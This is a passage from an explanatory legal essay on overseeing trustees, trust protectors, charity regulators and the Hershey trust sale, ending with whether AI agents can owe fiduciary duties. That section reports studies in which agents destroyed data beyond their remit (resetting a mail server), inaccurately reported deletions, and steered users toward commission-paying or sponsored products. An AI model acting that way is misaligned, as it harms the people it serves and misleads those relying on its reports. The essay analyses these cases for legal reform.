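Section 10 requires the uncle and the trust company to give each other any information reasonably related to both their jobs, even if nobody asks. If the company needs $40,000 in cash for September's school fees, it must tell him. If he has put most of the money into something hard to sell, he must tell the company. Each can rely on what the other reports, unless doing so would be willful misconduct.

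Under section 11, neither has to monitor the other, or tell anyone that it would have acted differently, unless the deed requires it. The drafters were responding to *Rollins v Branch Banking & Trust* (2002), in which someone other than the trustee controlled a trust's investments and failed to diversify them. The Virginia court held the trustee liable for not warning the beneficiaries about the risk, though not for the failure to diversify. Many states then changed their laws to prevent similar rulings.

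### When both may stand by

Morley and Sitkoff say a duty to warn would undo section 9 through a "backdoor." If the trust company had to warn the family about every investment it disliked, it would have to assess every investment, and the family would probably pay for two investment managers. Section 11 also provides that a trustee who volunteers a warning does not take on a duty to keep monitoring, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

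The drafters' comments, reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019), add that beneficiaries are owed more duties under the Act than in an ordinary trust, because the director has all of a trustee's usual duties for the powers he holds and the directed trustee must also avoid willful misconduct.

This is true in theory, but suppose the uncle puts 80 percent of the fund into a friend's restaurant chain. The trust company's staff think this is reckless. They buy the shares efficiently, as section 9 requires, and section 11 lets them say nothing to the children's parents. If the chain fails, the fund loses $8 million. The family can sue the uncle, but he has only a house and a pension, which won't cover the loss. The company might be able to pay, but it probably isn't liable.

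Under the Act, the uncle likewise doesn't have to tell the parents if he notices that the company is overpaying for tax advice, because tax advice isn't his job.

Some judges have resisted this division of responsibility. In *Jo Ann Howard v Cassity* (2017), a federal appeals court considered a statute that appeared to relieve a trustee of all liability for an adviser's investment decisions. The court held that a trustee must always make sure trust money is prudently invested, and must monitor an adviser who makes the decisions. The traditional rule for two trustees who serve together is also stricter than section 11. Each must take reasonable care to stop the other from committing a breach, even in matters the settlor left to the other. Section 12 of the Act lets a settlor relax that rule too.

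Defenders of section 11 can reply that a directed trustee must still send its usual reports and answer reasonable questions. An attentive adult who read that 80 percent of the fund was in one restaurant chain would probably object, but a three-year-old or someone in McLean's position would not. *Oversight of Trustee*, part of a Missouri guide for lawyers, warns that the law sends a trustee's reports to disabled beneficiaries who may be unable to understand them. It advises that if the beneficiary has no guardian, the deed should authorise a relative, an independent person, a committee or a court to review and question the reports.

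This seems better than making everyone monitor everyone else, and the Act allows it, because section 11 applies only if the deed doesn't provide otherwise. But the drafter may forget to include it. Somebody may still read the reports in a family of capable adults, but perhaps nobody will in a trust for absent parties. A better default would require the director or the trustee to raise serious concerns whenever no beneficiary can read the reports and nobody else has the job of doing so.

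Section 11 is particularly awkward for enforcers. The drafters' comments treat the person who enforces a trust for a pet as a trust director. Section 8 makes her responsible for failing to use her power to sue, but section 11 appears to excuse her from looking for wrongdoing that would justify a suit.

Cost is also a weaker excuse for not monitoring when an AI agent does the work. If the trust company's agent already processes every instruction from the uncle, the company could have it alert the parents whenever one holding exceeds 30 percent of the fund. But somebody has to give the agent that task. Otherwise, one agent might approve a payment and another send it, with neither set up to check the other.

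Families can't assume that every state will adopt the Act unchanged. States compete for trust business, and Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts Welcome to the Situs Wars* (2026) cites the Act as a uniform law that states alter to attract that business. Settlors and trust companies choose where to set up a trust, and the youngest beneficiaries have no say. A trust company has a reason to prefer a state that requires less of it.

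### An overseer who was also the owner

Even a strict duty to monitor would do little good if the overseer served someone else's interests. Ponder had business ties to the trustees he had appointed. In *Mezhprom v Pugachev* (2017), the overseer was the man who had put the money into the trusts.

Sergei Pugachev, a Russian businessman, set up five New Zealand trusts and was both their protector and one of their beneficiaries. The trustees needed his consent for almost anything important. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* describes how, in theory, the trustees would propose and the protector would approve, but he could also replace the trustees "with or without cause". A Russian bank pursuing him argued in the English High Court that the trusts' assets were really his.

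Birss, the judge in *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others*, had to decide whether Pugachev held these powers as a fiduciary. If he did, he had to use them for all the beneficiaries. According to HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017), Birss held that a protector isn't always a fiduciary and that it depends on the deed. These deeds let Pugachev use his powers in his "own selfish interests". Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors [2017] EWHC 2426 (Ch)* (2017) explains that he had therefore kept ultimate ownership and control of the assets. Birss held in the alternative that the trusts were shams, meaning the documents disguised the real arrangement.

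On paper, these trusts had trustees to manage the money and a protector to restrain them, but Pugachev was himself the protector and could dismiss any trustee who displeased him. Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts* notes that the result might have been different if someone else had been protector. The same powers are less worrying when the person holding them cannot benefit from them.

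Birss's approach treats the trust property as the protector's own, which helps the protector's creditors but leaves the other beneficiaries with no claim to it. The judge in the Bermuda dispute over the withheld accounts instead required a protector with a personal stake to act for the beneficiaries, which preserves the trust for all of them.

### When a protector is worth the cost

In *Trust Protectors, Agency Costs, and Fiduciary Duty* (2006), the law professor Stewart Sterk examined how protectors can reduce the agency costs of trusts by restraining the trustee. But a protector also has power over other people's money, which can create a second set of agency costs. Sterk asked whether protectors owe duties that anyone can enforce, and how their powers affect the trustee's responsibilities. He thought the answers might depend on why the settlor appointed the protector and with which powers.

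To see both effects in the education fund, suppose the trust company's AI agent picks investments that overcharge the fund by $50,000 a year, and the family can hire a protector for $15,000 a year. If nothing else changes, the protector is worth hiring when she has more than a 30 percent chance of stopping the overcharge.

But the trust company may leave the checking to the protector once she is appointed. Suppose its own staff had a 50 percent chance of catching the overcharge, so the fund could expect to lose $25,000 a year. If only the protector checks, and she has a 40 percent chance of catching it, the expected loss rises to $30,000. Her fee brings the total to $45,000 a year, which is $20,000 more than the family could expect to lose without her.

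A protector is therefore most useful when she checks something the trustee would otherwise neglect, and least useful when her approval relieves the trustee of responsibility for its own checks or when she is really there to preserve the settlor's control. The Uniform Directed Trust Act answers Sterk's questions by making most directors fiduciaries and reducing the duties of trustees who follow their directions. That gives beneficiaries a clear person to sue, but it also makes the trustee more likely to stop checking.

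### Grounds for removing an overseer

Section 16 of the Act applies the rules on trustee removal, resignation and vacancies to directors, unless the deed provides otherwise. If the only investment director leaves, a court should usually appoint another. If three of five people with a joint power remain, the court may leave the other two places empty.

A South Dakota Legislature bill lists typical grounds for removing an enforcer. A court may remove an enforcer who has committed a serious breach of duty, or who is unfit or unwilling to serve. It may also remove one because of a significant and "unjustified" lack of cooperation or hostility between the enforcer and the trustee, protector or adviser. A substantial change in circumstances can also help justify removal.

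Hostility is a risky ground for removing someone whose job is to challenge a trustee, especially at the trustee's request. An enforcer who demands receipts every month and threatens to sue may be unpleasant to deal with because she is doing her job well. Much depends on how judges apply the word "unjustified". Before removing her, a court should find out whether her complaints were correct.

A settlor can give someone the power to dismiss the overseer without a court hearing. Under the prevailing American rule, that person needs no reason unless the trust requires one. This is quick and cheap, and it may suit a family whose protector has stopped answering letters. But if the trust company held the power, it could dismiss the aunt as soon as she questioned its fees.

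The Uniform Directed Trust Act excludes powers to appoint or remove trustees and directors, leaving them to other law. Ponder had only powers of this kind, so even if the Act had been in force, its rules on directors would apparently not have applied to him. The court would still have had to work out his duties from the deed.

### Where the chain of overseers ends

If the trust company needs an overseer, the overseer may need one too, and so on. Each extra overseer costs money and may assume that somebody else is checking. Trust law ends this chain by making the overseer answerable to a court.

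A court can check the overseer only if several rules work together. Fiduciary duties give the judge a standard for deciding whether the overseer has done wrong. Someone must also have the right to bring the matter to court. Beneficiaries usually do, and a trustee may be able to ask for an enforcer's removal. The judge can then order repayment, remove the overseer or appoint a replacement. The Uniform Directed Trust Act was drafted with the expectation that a court could also break a deadlock between directors who share a power.

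Overseers need access to the court too. In *Schwartz v Wellin* (2014), a federal court in South Carolina held that a protector had no standing to sue. Section 6 of the Act may prevent that result by letting a director sue when doing so is an appropriate way to use the powers given by the deed. For example, a director could normally go to court if the trustee ignored their instructions.

The Act also limits an overseer's power to forgive. A deed may let a director release a trustee from liability, but the release has no effect if the trustee's breach was willful misconduct, if the trustee obtained the release improperly, or if the director didn't know the important facts. An uncle serving as director who signs a release without learning what the trust company's AI agent did probably hasn't released the company from liability.

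A settlor can also have the trustee and the overseer check each other, so that each can take the other to court. This may cost less than hiring a third person, but it works only if the two are independent of each other. It would not have worked in the McLean trust, because Ponder was too closely connected to the trustees he appointed.

Judges are a reasonable final check because they have no share in the money, don't owe their jobs to the trustee or the overseer, and can be reversed on appeal, though someone still has to bring them a case.

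In McLean's case, the trust sued after his mother became a trustee. The claim against Ponder took nine years and recovered nothing. A court had found McLean legally incompetent in 2001, but his personal claims failed because the trial court ruled them too late.

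## How well do attorneys general and charity regulators enforce for the public?

McLean's trust got to court after his mother became a trustee. A charity that feeds homeless people or pays for cancer research may have nobody in her position and so depend on a public official to sue. In the United States this is usually the state attorney general, and in England and Wales mainly the Charity Commission. These officials have strong powers but too few staff to look closely at most charities. They can also step in for the wrong reasons, as Pennsylvania's attorney general probably did in 2002 when he blocked the sale of the Hershey chocolate company.

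### Why a charity needs no named beneficiaries

Suppose the grandmother had left her $10 million to educate poor children in her county instead of her own grandchildren. No particular child would have a right to a grant, and a child the trustees turned down could not normally sue, but the trust would still be valid. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) explains that the law regards the children who receive grants as a means of benefiting the public, and the attorney general sues on the public's behalf. In exchange for that benefit, the trust may last forever and is exempt from most taxes.

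*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) traces enforcement by attorneys general to fifteenth-century England, where the attorney general brought charity cases for the Crown. A 1601 statute added publicly appointed commissioners. Its preamble, quoted in *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen, 2016), states that money given for schools, bridges and the poor had not been spent as intended because of fraud, breach of trust and negligence.

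### What the officials can do

An American attorney general's authority comes partly from old court decisions and partly from statutes, so it varies by state. Many states let the attorney general investigate charities, and most require charities to file regular reports. Regulators rely heavily on Form 990, a federal tax form that covers a charity's finances, board members and dealings with insiders. Lott and colleagues found that 22 states also required some charities to file audited accounts, and that 43 percent of the attorney general offices they reviewed had to be notified of mergers.

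An attorney general who suspects wrongdoing can ask a court to make trustees repay money, to remove them, or to close a sham charity and bar the people behind it from charity work. In most states the attorney general must be a party to any lawsuit about a charitable trust, so the trustees can't quietly settle with whoever is suing them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charitable assets to review OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

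Officials often settle problems without going to court. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, 98 percent of offices reported writing to charities about problems, while 79 percent reported using litigation such as injunctions. The survey did not measure how often offices used each method.

The Charity Commission can do more without going to court. It keeps the public register of charities, and larger charities must send it their accounts every year. In its most serious cases it opens a statutory inquiry, during which it can demand documents, freeze bank accounts, suspend trustees and appoint a temporary manager. If it finds misconduct or mismanagement, it can remove a trustee itself. A trustee who objects can appeal to a tribunal, so the trustee, rather than the regulator, has to start the case. The Commission can also bring court proceedings with the Attorney General's agreement.

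### How many people do the work

Lott and colleagues at Columbia Law School, the Urban Institute and state charity offices produced the first systematic study of American charity regulators, using data from 2013 and 2014. Their staff count still appears to be the latest national one. The 48 states and territories that reported staffing had about 355 people overseeing charities, including accountants and support staff.

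| Full-time-equivalent staff | Share of states and territories |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 9.9 | 51% |
| 10 or more | 19% |

In more than half of these places, fewer than three full-time staff did all the work. In a small office, the lawyer responsible for charities may also handle consumer fraud. Staffing had mostly held steady since the 2008 recession, but Lott and colleagues note that many offices could hardly have shrunk. Of the 39 offices they interviewed, 62 percent named dishonest fundraising as a common area of enforcement, and only 36 percent named the enforcement of trusts. Donors angered by fundraising fraud complain, but probably nobody would complain if the county education fund's AI agent picked overpriced investments.

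A follow-up by the Urban Institute found that offices with more staff tended to do a wider range of enforcement and outreach. But the Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* cautions that the data do not measure the strength or amount of enforcement, so an office with ten lawyers might still miss most breaches.

The Charity Commission is much larger. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) lists 443 people on its payroll in March 2026, including eight board members, and a budget of £33.4 million. It had 171,112 charities on its register, or about 386 for each person on the payroll, and about £195 to spend per charity. That would not pay for a careful review of even a small charity's accounts, so the Commission concentrates on cases that look risky.

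The Charity Commission opened 69 statutory inquiries that year, down from 112. Stone King (2026), a law firm, explains that the earlier figure was unusually high because the Commission had opened inquiries into charities that repeatedly failed to file their accounts. The backlog of less serious cases is growing, though. The Commission's *Casework and registrations data* shows active cases about concerns at charities rising from 1,367 in the spring quarter of 2025 to 1,833 in the first quarter of 2026. The government has raised the Commission's funding by 25 percent, but its chair, Julia Unwin, would not promise shorter waits soon, according to Civil Society's *‘Immediate’ cut to wait times not guaranteed, says commission chair* (2026).

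Regulators with so little time for each charity depend on others to report problems. Civil Society's *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026) reports that the Commission received 594 disclosures from whistleblowers in the year to March 2026, 61 percent of them from current or former employees. A charity that replaces its bookkeepers with AI agents will have fewer employees who might notice a false invoice and report it.

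More staff and stronger powers also don't guarantee that a regulator will use them well. An ombudsman criticised how the Commission had handled sexual abuse concerns at two charities, and the Commission took the ombudsman to court. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found the Commission in contempt for trying to stop or delay critical reports to Parliament, according to Civil Society's *Commission apologises ‘unreservedly’ after being found in contempt of parliament* (2026). That October another committee questioned whether the Commission had used its existing powers boldly enough. Civil Society's *MPs urge wider review of commission’s powers and ‘fundamental’ culture change* reports that the Commission accepted the committee's recommendations. A retired appeal judge is now reviewing the two cases, but the complainants needed an ombudsman and Parliament to get that review.

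### How an attorney general stopped the Hershey sale

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey founded a boarding school for orphans and set up a charitable trust to pay for it. By 2002 the trust held a little under a third of the Hershey company's shares, which carried more than three-quarters of the votes. The shares made up roughly half of the trust's wealth, so a few bad years for the company could hurt the school. The attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees in December 2001 to diversify the trust's investments.

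On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. People in the town of Hershey feared losing their jobs. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, was then the Republican candidate for governor, and both he and his Democratic opponent opposed the sale. Fisher went to the local court, which temporarily blocked the sale on 4 September.

The trustees met on 17 September to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, had offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Near midnight the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. An appeals court upheld the injunction the next day. In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had wanted to sell. By then he had lost the election, despite advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey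 jobs.

Pennsylvania also changed its law. Trustees of a charity with a controlling stake like this one must now notify the attorney general before selling the stake. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

### What the share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changes a company's value. They measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 100 trading days before the announcement. They used this to estimate the expected return on each later day as a constant plus the market's return multiplied by Hershey's usual sensitivity to the market. They attributed the difference between the actual and expected returns, called the "abnormal return", to the news.

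| Trading day in 2002 | News | Previous close | Close | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | $62.50 | $78.30 | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | $75.60 | $72.51 | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have dropped the sale | $73.81 | $65.00 | About −12% |

With only one company to study, an ordinary movement in the share price could have looked like an effect of the news. Klick and Sitkoff therefore ran the same calculation for 600 randomly chosen days in the three years before and after the sale period. The moves on 25 July and 18 September were far outside the normal range. The result for the injunction was weaker, since moves that large occurred about 9 percent of the time.

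Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, or 15 percent of its assets. Both figures look too high, because they multiplied 25.5 percent by the company's market value of $10.7 billion at the end of 25 July, which already included that day's jump. Applying the percentage to the previous day's value gives a loss of about $2.2 billion, including nearly $700 million for the trust, which is still a very large loss for a charity whose school had about 1,700 pupils.

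Klick and Sitkoff argue that the trust lost money even if the higher price reflected only investors' expectation that a buyer would overpay, and not how well the company was run, because the trust could have taken the buyer's money and spent it on children. That seems right. It is harder to say how much of the loss Fisher caused. The trustees themselves rejected the bids, and some had always opposed selling, but they voted under an injunction he had obtained and after weeks of public pressure that he had added to.

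Klick and Sitkoff conclude that elected attorneys general mostly leave charities alone because checking an ordinary charity's accounts wins few votes. They also conclude that when a charity becomes news, an attorney general may do what local voters want even if it harms the charity's purpose. Hershey's workers could vote in Pennsylvania, but the needy children whom a richer trust might have helped could not. A bigger budget might reduce the neglect, but it wouldn't change whom the attorney general wants to please. Klick and Sitkoff accept that other interventions may be better than the one at Hershey, and a single case can't show how often politics distorts such decisions.

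### The case for stopping the sale

Fisher's office agreed that the trust had too much of its money in one company and that diversifying was desirable, but argued that nothing required a sale within days or weeks. The judge added that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs. A court can lift an injunction more easily than it can put a company back together after a buyer has closed its factories. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, though a delay can also drive bidders away.

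The money might not have reached many children either. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown dramatically. A defender of Fisher could say that he protected thousands of livelihoods at the expense of a fund that already had more money than it needed. Klick and Sitkoff answer that a trust with too much money should open more schools, and that courts should be able to make it do so.

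Fisher argued more broadly that the public at large is "the ultimate beneficiary" of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. This greatly extends the usual explanation of why attorneys general enforce charitable trusts. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its own purpose, and the deed said the income was to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, which accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, calls the attorney general's handling of the case "outrageous".

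The trustees had the better argument. If Fisher was right, an attorney general could make the county education fund keep its shares in a failing local factory to protect jobs, leaving less money for the poor children it was meant to educate. Somebody should speak for a town that depends on one employer, but a governor or a legislature can do that with public money. Keeping the company didn't protect every job, either. In 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines and lay off 1,500 people. The trust's portfolio also stayed risky, with more than two-thirds of its investments still in the company, according to Fortune (2016).

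### Who else may sue

A charity's trustees can sue their fellow trustees, and they are well placed to do so because they see the accounts. In *Holt v College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's highest court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to change what the college taught, noting that the attorney general might not know about misconduct that fellow trustees could see. But trustees are often friends, and one who approved a bad decision has good reason to keep quiet about it.

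Donors traditionally could not sue unless they had kept that right when they made the gift. By 2008 almost half the states let them sue without having kept it, many by adopting the Uniform Trust Code. New York's courts began allowing such suits in *Smithers v St Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), which let a donor's widow, acting for his estate, sue over the hospital's use of the $10 million he had given for an alcoholism treatment centre, even though the attorney general had already negotiated a settlement. Donors know what they intended and may care a great deal about it, but they eventually die, and someone who gave $20 has little reason to hire a lawyer.

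Courts sometimes let a person sue if they have a "special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public. In *Hooker v Edes Home* (1990), a District of Columbia court allowed elderly women who qualified for places in a charitable home to challenge its closure. The women belonged to a small and clearly defined group. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was stricter with the Hershey school's alumni association. According to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*, the Hersheys had created the association, and its office was on the school grounds. Its complaints led the attorney general to investigate and seek reforms. When the attorney general later agreed to weaker reforms, the association went to court, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that it had no standing. The former pupils probably knew more about the school than anyone in the attorney general's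 office did, but they no longer had a stake in it.

A few states let a private person, called a relator, bring a case that the attorney general has chosen not to pursue. Traditionally a relator needs the attorney general's permission, sues in the attorney general's name and bears the cost. Similarly, in England someone with an interest in a charity usually needs the Charity Commission's permission to sue, but can ask a High Court judge for permission if the Commission refuses.

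### Too few lawsuits or too many

The law limits these rights because a charity usually has to defend itself with money meant for its work. If everyone in the county could sue the education fund, any parent whose child missed out on a grant might do so. If getting a weak claim dismissed cost the fund $30,000, two such claims a year would cost more than the $50,000 it loses to overpriced investments. People who dislike what a charity does could also sue just to wear it down. Unwin writes in the Charity Commission's annual report that the Commission must likewise avoid "being weaponised" by a charity's opponents.

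But if enforcement relies only on the attorney general, many breaches will go unchallenged, especially in a state where one lawyer covers charities part-time. Gillen suggests a compromise for all trusts, in which a settlor could name extra enforcers and a court could allow other people to sue unless the settlor had ruled that out. The court would turn away vexatious claims and those that would not serve the trust's interests.

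This is better than either extreme. It would work best if the applicant had to go to the attorney general first and could ask a judge after, say, ninety days without a decision. The judge could then limit the case to the complaint that had some evidence behind it. Outsiders would also need a way to see the accounts, or the only applicants with evidence would be the charity's own staff. Nobody can predict with much confidence how many weak claims would follow. Counting the cases in states that already let donors sue, and adding up what they cost the charities, would be more useful than further argument about excessive litigation.

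Klick and Sitkoff think their findings give tentative support to adding enforcers with better incentives. More enforcers would help with neglect, but it is hard to see how they would have helped the Hershey trust. Milton Hershey died in 1945, so he couldn't have sued as the donor. The alumni association would probably have sided with the attorney general if it had been able to sue in 2002, since its president called the plan to sell "despicable". The trustees who wanted to sell were already in court and needed a judge who would hold the attorney general to the purpose written in the deed.

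## Does an AI agent owe duties that anyone could enforce?

An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, because it isn't a legal person that can own property or sign a contract. Any duty belongs to a person or company behind it. The grandchildren in the education fund example are better protected than most people whom AI agents serve, because a trust company already owes them duties. Many others have no trustee, and most proposals for new duties would protect only whoever gives the agent its instructions.

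### Why the law treats an AI agent as a tool

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt points out that the drafters limited this to the law "at present" and cited only one article in support. Some scholars would apply agency law more fully as software becomes more autonomous.

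Air Canada tried to use a similar idea to avoid liability. Its website chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. When he brought a claim, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) calls the airline's argument predictable and warns that the more people treat software as an independent actor, the more companies will use it to limit their own liability.

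Under agency law, whether a principal has to pay for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal had over the agent. Kolt warns that if courts applied that rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

Lawmakers could make AI agents legal persons and give them money to pay damages, but the threat of losing that money would deter only an agent built to value it. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that an AI programmed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

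### Whom the grandchildren could sue

The trust company is the education fund's trustee, no matter how much of the work its AI agent does. Suppose a court appoints a representative for the younger grandchildren. She finds that the agent paid $40,000 to a school that none of them attends and has been choosing overpriced investments.

The payment is the easier claim because it broke the terms of the trust, and a trustee normally has to reimburse the trust for a payment to the wrong person even if it acted honestly. The investments are harder because American law judges them by the prudent investor rule, which requires the trustee to manage the whole portfolio with reasonable care and skill. An article published by LexBlog assumes that trustees will use AI to invest and discusses when this satisfies the rule. The representative would probably have to show that a careful trustee would have tested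 the agent better or noticed the fees.

The trust company might argue that it delegated the investing. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee who takes reasonable care in choosing, instructing and reviewing an outside manager isn't liable for the manager's decisions. The manager then owes the trust a duty of care and can be sued for breaching it. That defence shouldn't cover a trustee's own AI agent, because the agent cannot take over the duty. If the company hired an outside firm that used an AI agent, the defence might succeed, and the representative would have to sue the firm instead.

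She would find it much harder to sue the AI model's developer, with which the grandchildren have no contract. Cheong and colleagues explain that the user and the firms that train a model, host it and build products on it all influence what an agent does. Without internal records, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a bad decision came from careless testing or a deliberate trade-off. Employers normally have to pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, and some scholars would make AI providers liable in the same way. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this fits, because courts often ask whether an employee was pursuing personal ends, a question that makes little sense for software.

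They suggest making companies liable for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault, or requiring the party that controls the evidence to show that it wasn't to blame. The second idea would particularly help the representative, because the trust company and the developer have the records and the children she represents saw nothing.

### Could an AI be the trustee?

Murphy and Hirsch (2025) raise the idea of a trustee AI trained on the settlor's wishes. The grandmother could spend several weeks answering questions about gap years, flying lessons and second degrees. After her death, the system could use her answers to predict what she would have thought of a course that didn't exist in her lifetime.

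The legal scholar Lloyd Brown argued in the same year that an AI cannot be a trustee. He is right about the law as it stands. A trustee has to hold the trust property, and software cannot own anything. It also could not repay the fund after a breach. A family could set up a company to own the fund and let an AI run it, but the company would then be the trustee. Someone would have to make sure it had enough money to pay a claim.

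Even if the law changed, an AI trained to predict a settlor's wishes could put them ahead of the beneficiaries' interests. The Jersey protector who saw himself as the "living guardian" of the settlor's wishes made this mistake, and an AI could repeat it for a century. If the grandmother distrusted art schools, the AI might still be turning down art students in 2060. It would be safer as an adviser whose predictions the trust company could reject.

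Cheong and colleagues also doubt that today's agents can do what fiduciary duties require. They cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which one agent reset a mail server to delete a single email. Another assured a researcher that it had deleted some names that were still in its current session. A fiduciary has to report honestly on what it has done, and this agent could not, even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In another study they cite, an agent used up to thirty times as much computing on one run of a coding task as on another run of the same task, so it would struggle to tell a client in advance what a job would cost.

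Desai and Riedl find Shapira and colleagues' work less alarming. They stress that malicious users prompted the harmful acts, often with considerable effort, and that some attempts failed. This is only modest comfort for a trustee, because the education fund's agent will receive emails from schools, tutors and strangers, some of whom may be willing to make that effort to get at $10 million.

Judges will still need a standard for what counts as careless, even if models keep improving quickly and avoid many of these errors. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts can compare a surgeon or a broker with others in the profession, using licensing rules and decades of malpractice cases. AI agents have benchmarks, which rank models but don't establish whether a trust company's agent should have noticed an excessive fee.

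### Loyalty to whom?

Most reformers would put the duties on companies. Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI systems currently owe their users no fiduciary duty, and suggests that the companies that design and deploy them could owe it instead.

Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts can start recognizing fiduciary duties for AI systems now, without new legislation. To decide whether a duty arises, courts would look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself, and how people actually rely on it. Any duty would fall on the deployer, who couldn't escape it through standard terms of service. More than a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to their users. That attempt failed, and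 Marks argues that platforms were a poor fit because users don't entrust them with a defined task or depend on them in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, which encourages that kind of trust.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) would impose the duty on developers as well as deployers, especially in areas such as finance and health, and calls for Congress and regulators to be involved. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The Act would also prohibit agents from benefiting themselves or their providers at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

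These proposals are meant to prevent cases like one Desai and Riedl describe. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and it finds one for $350. Another shop sells the identical model for $300, but the agent's provider earns a commission from the first shop. The user is satisfied and never learns that they could have saved $50. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which most of the 23 models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would solve this, since a consumer may never see the options the agent passed over.

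These duties would help a shopper but would do much less for people who don't know an agent is working for them. Marks's duty depends on a user's trust in the system, but an unborn grandchild can't trust a system, and a patient left off a clinic's list may not know the list exists. The user of the education fund's agent is the trust company. If the company charged too much, an agent loyal only to its user might help write a report that made the fees hard to find.

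Kolt recognises that loyalty to one user is too narrow. He notes that agents can have several principals, just as trustees can have several beneficiaries. He wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests and values, but leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them. Serving wider interests could cause trouble for a trust. Pennsylvania's attorney general also had wider interests in mind when he blocked the Hershey sale. The grandchildren need an agent that works for them within the limits their grandmother set, even when the trust company gives the instructions.

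Kolt also discusses a presumption of disloyalty, adapted from privacy scholarship, which would require an agent to explain how its actions serve the user. A version for trusts could require the trust company to explain how an investment serves the grandchildren whenever the company or its AI supplier earns money from it.

### Building a trustee's duties into the software

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) start with an operator who already has fiduciary duties and ask how to build a system that carries them out. The designer first establishes the setting and identifies the principals, then assesses their interests and decides how to combine those interests when they conflict. After that, the designer aligns the system with the combined interests and decides how cautious it should be.

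This approach suits absent parties because the principals need not be the people operating the system. In one of Benthall and Shekman's examples, a medical AI acts in patients' best interests but also has a more strictly obedient interface for staff. The education fund's agent could likewise take instructions from the trust company's employees on routine matters but refuse an instruction that would sacrifice the grandchildren's interests.

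Those interests are hard to work out. A system can learn what people want from their behaviour or from their choices between options, but an unborn child provides neither. Benthall and Shekman suggest filling such gaps with legal standards of what a reasonable person in that position would want. The prudent investor rule is one of their examples of how the law can make a general duty more specific.

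They also ask how much the system should discount the future. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems through rewards, one can write the value of a situation as:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + β × E(V(s′)) ]

Here s is the fund's present situation, a is a possible action by the agent, and r is the immediate benefit. E(V(s′)) is the expected value of the situation that follows. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later benefits. If β is 0.95 a year, a benefit 27 years away counts for about a quarter as much as the same benefit today (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). A grandchild born in 2035 would reach university age in 2053, so the agent would give her education about a quarter of the weight of a course starting now. If β were 0.99, her education would get about three-quarters of that weight.

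For a trustee, choosing that number is a decision about impartiality between the eldest grandchild and the youngest, though an engineer might treat it as a routine setting. A representative for the unborn should ask what the number is and who chose it. Many agents have no explicit number and work from written instructions to "balance" present and future needs. They may still favour the present, and measuring by how much would take repeated tests with made-up requests.

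Some limits don't depend on the model's judgment. Desai and Riedl emphasise the controls that banks, shops and other services already place on software that connects to them, such as requiring it to log in. The trust company could give its agent a payment account that accepts only approved schools. The account would have blocked the $40,000 payment even if the agent had been tricked, although it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing an expensive fund on an approved list.

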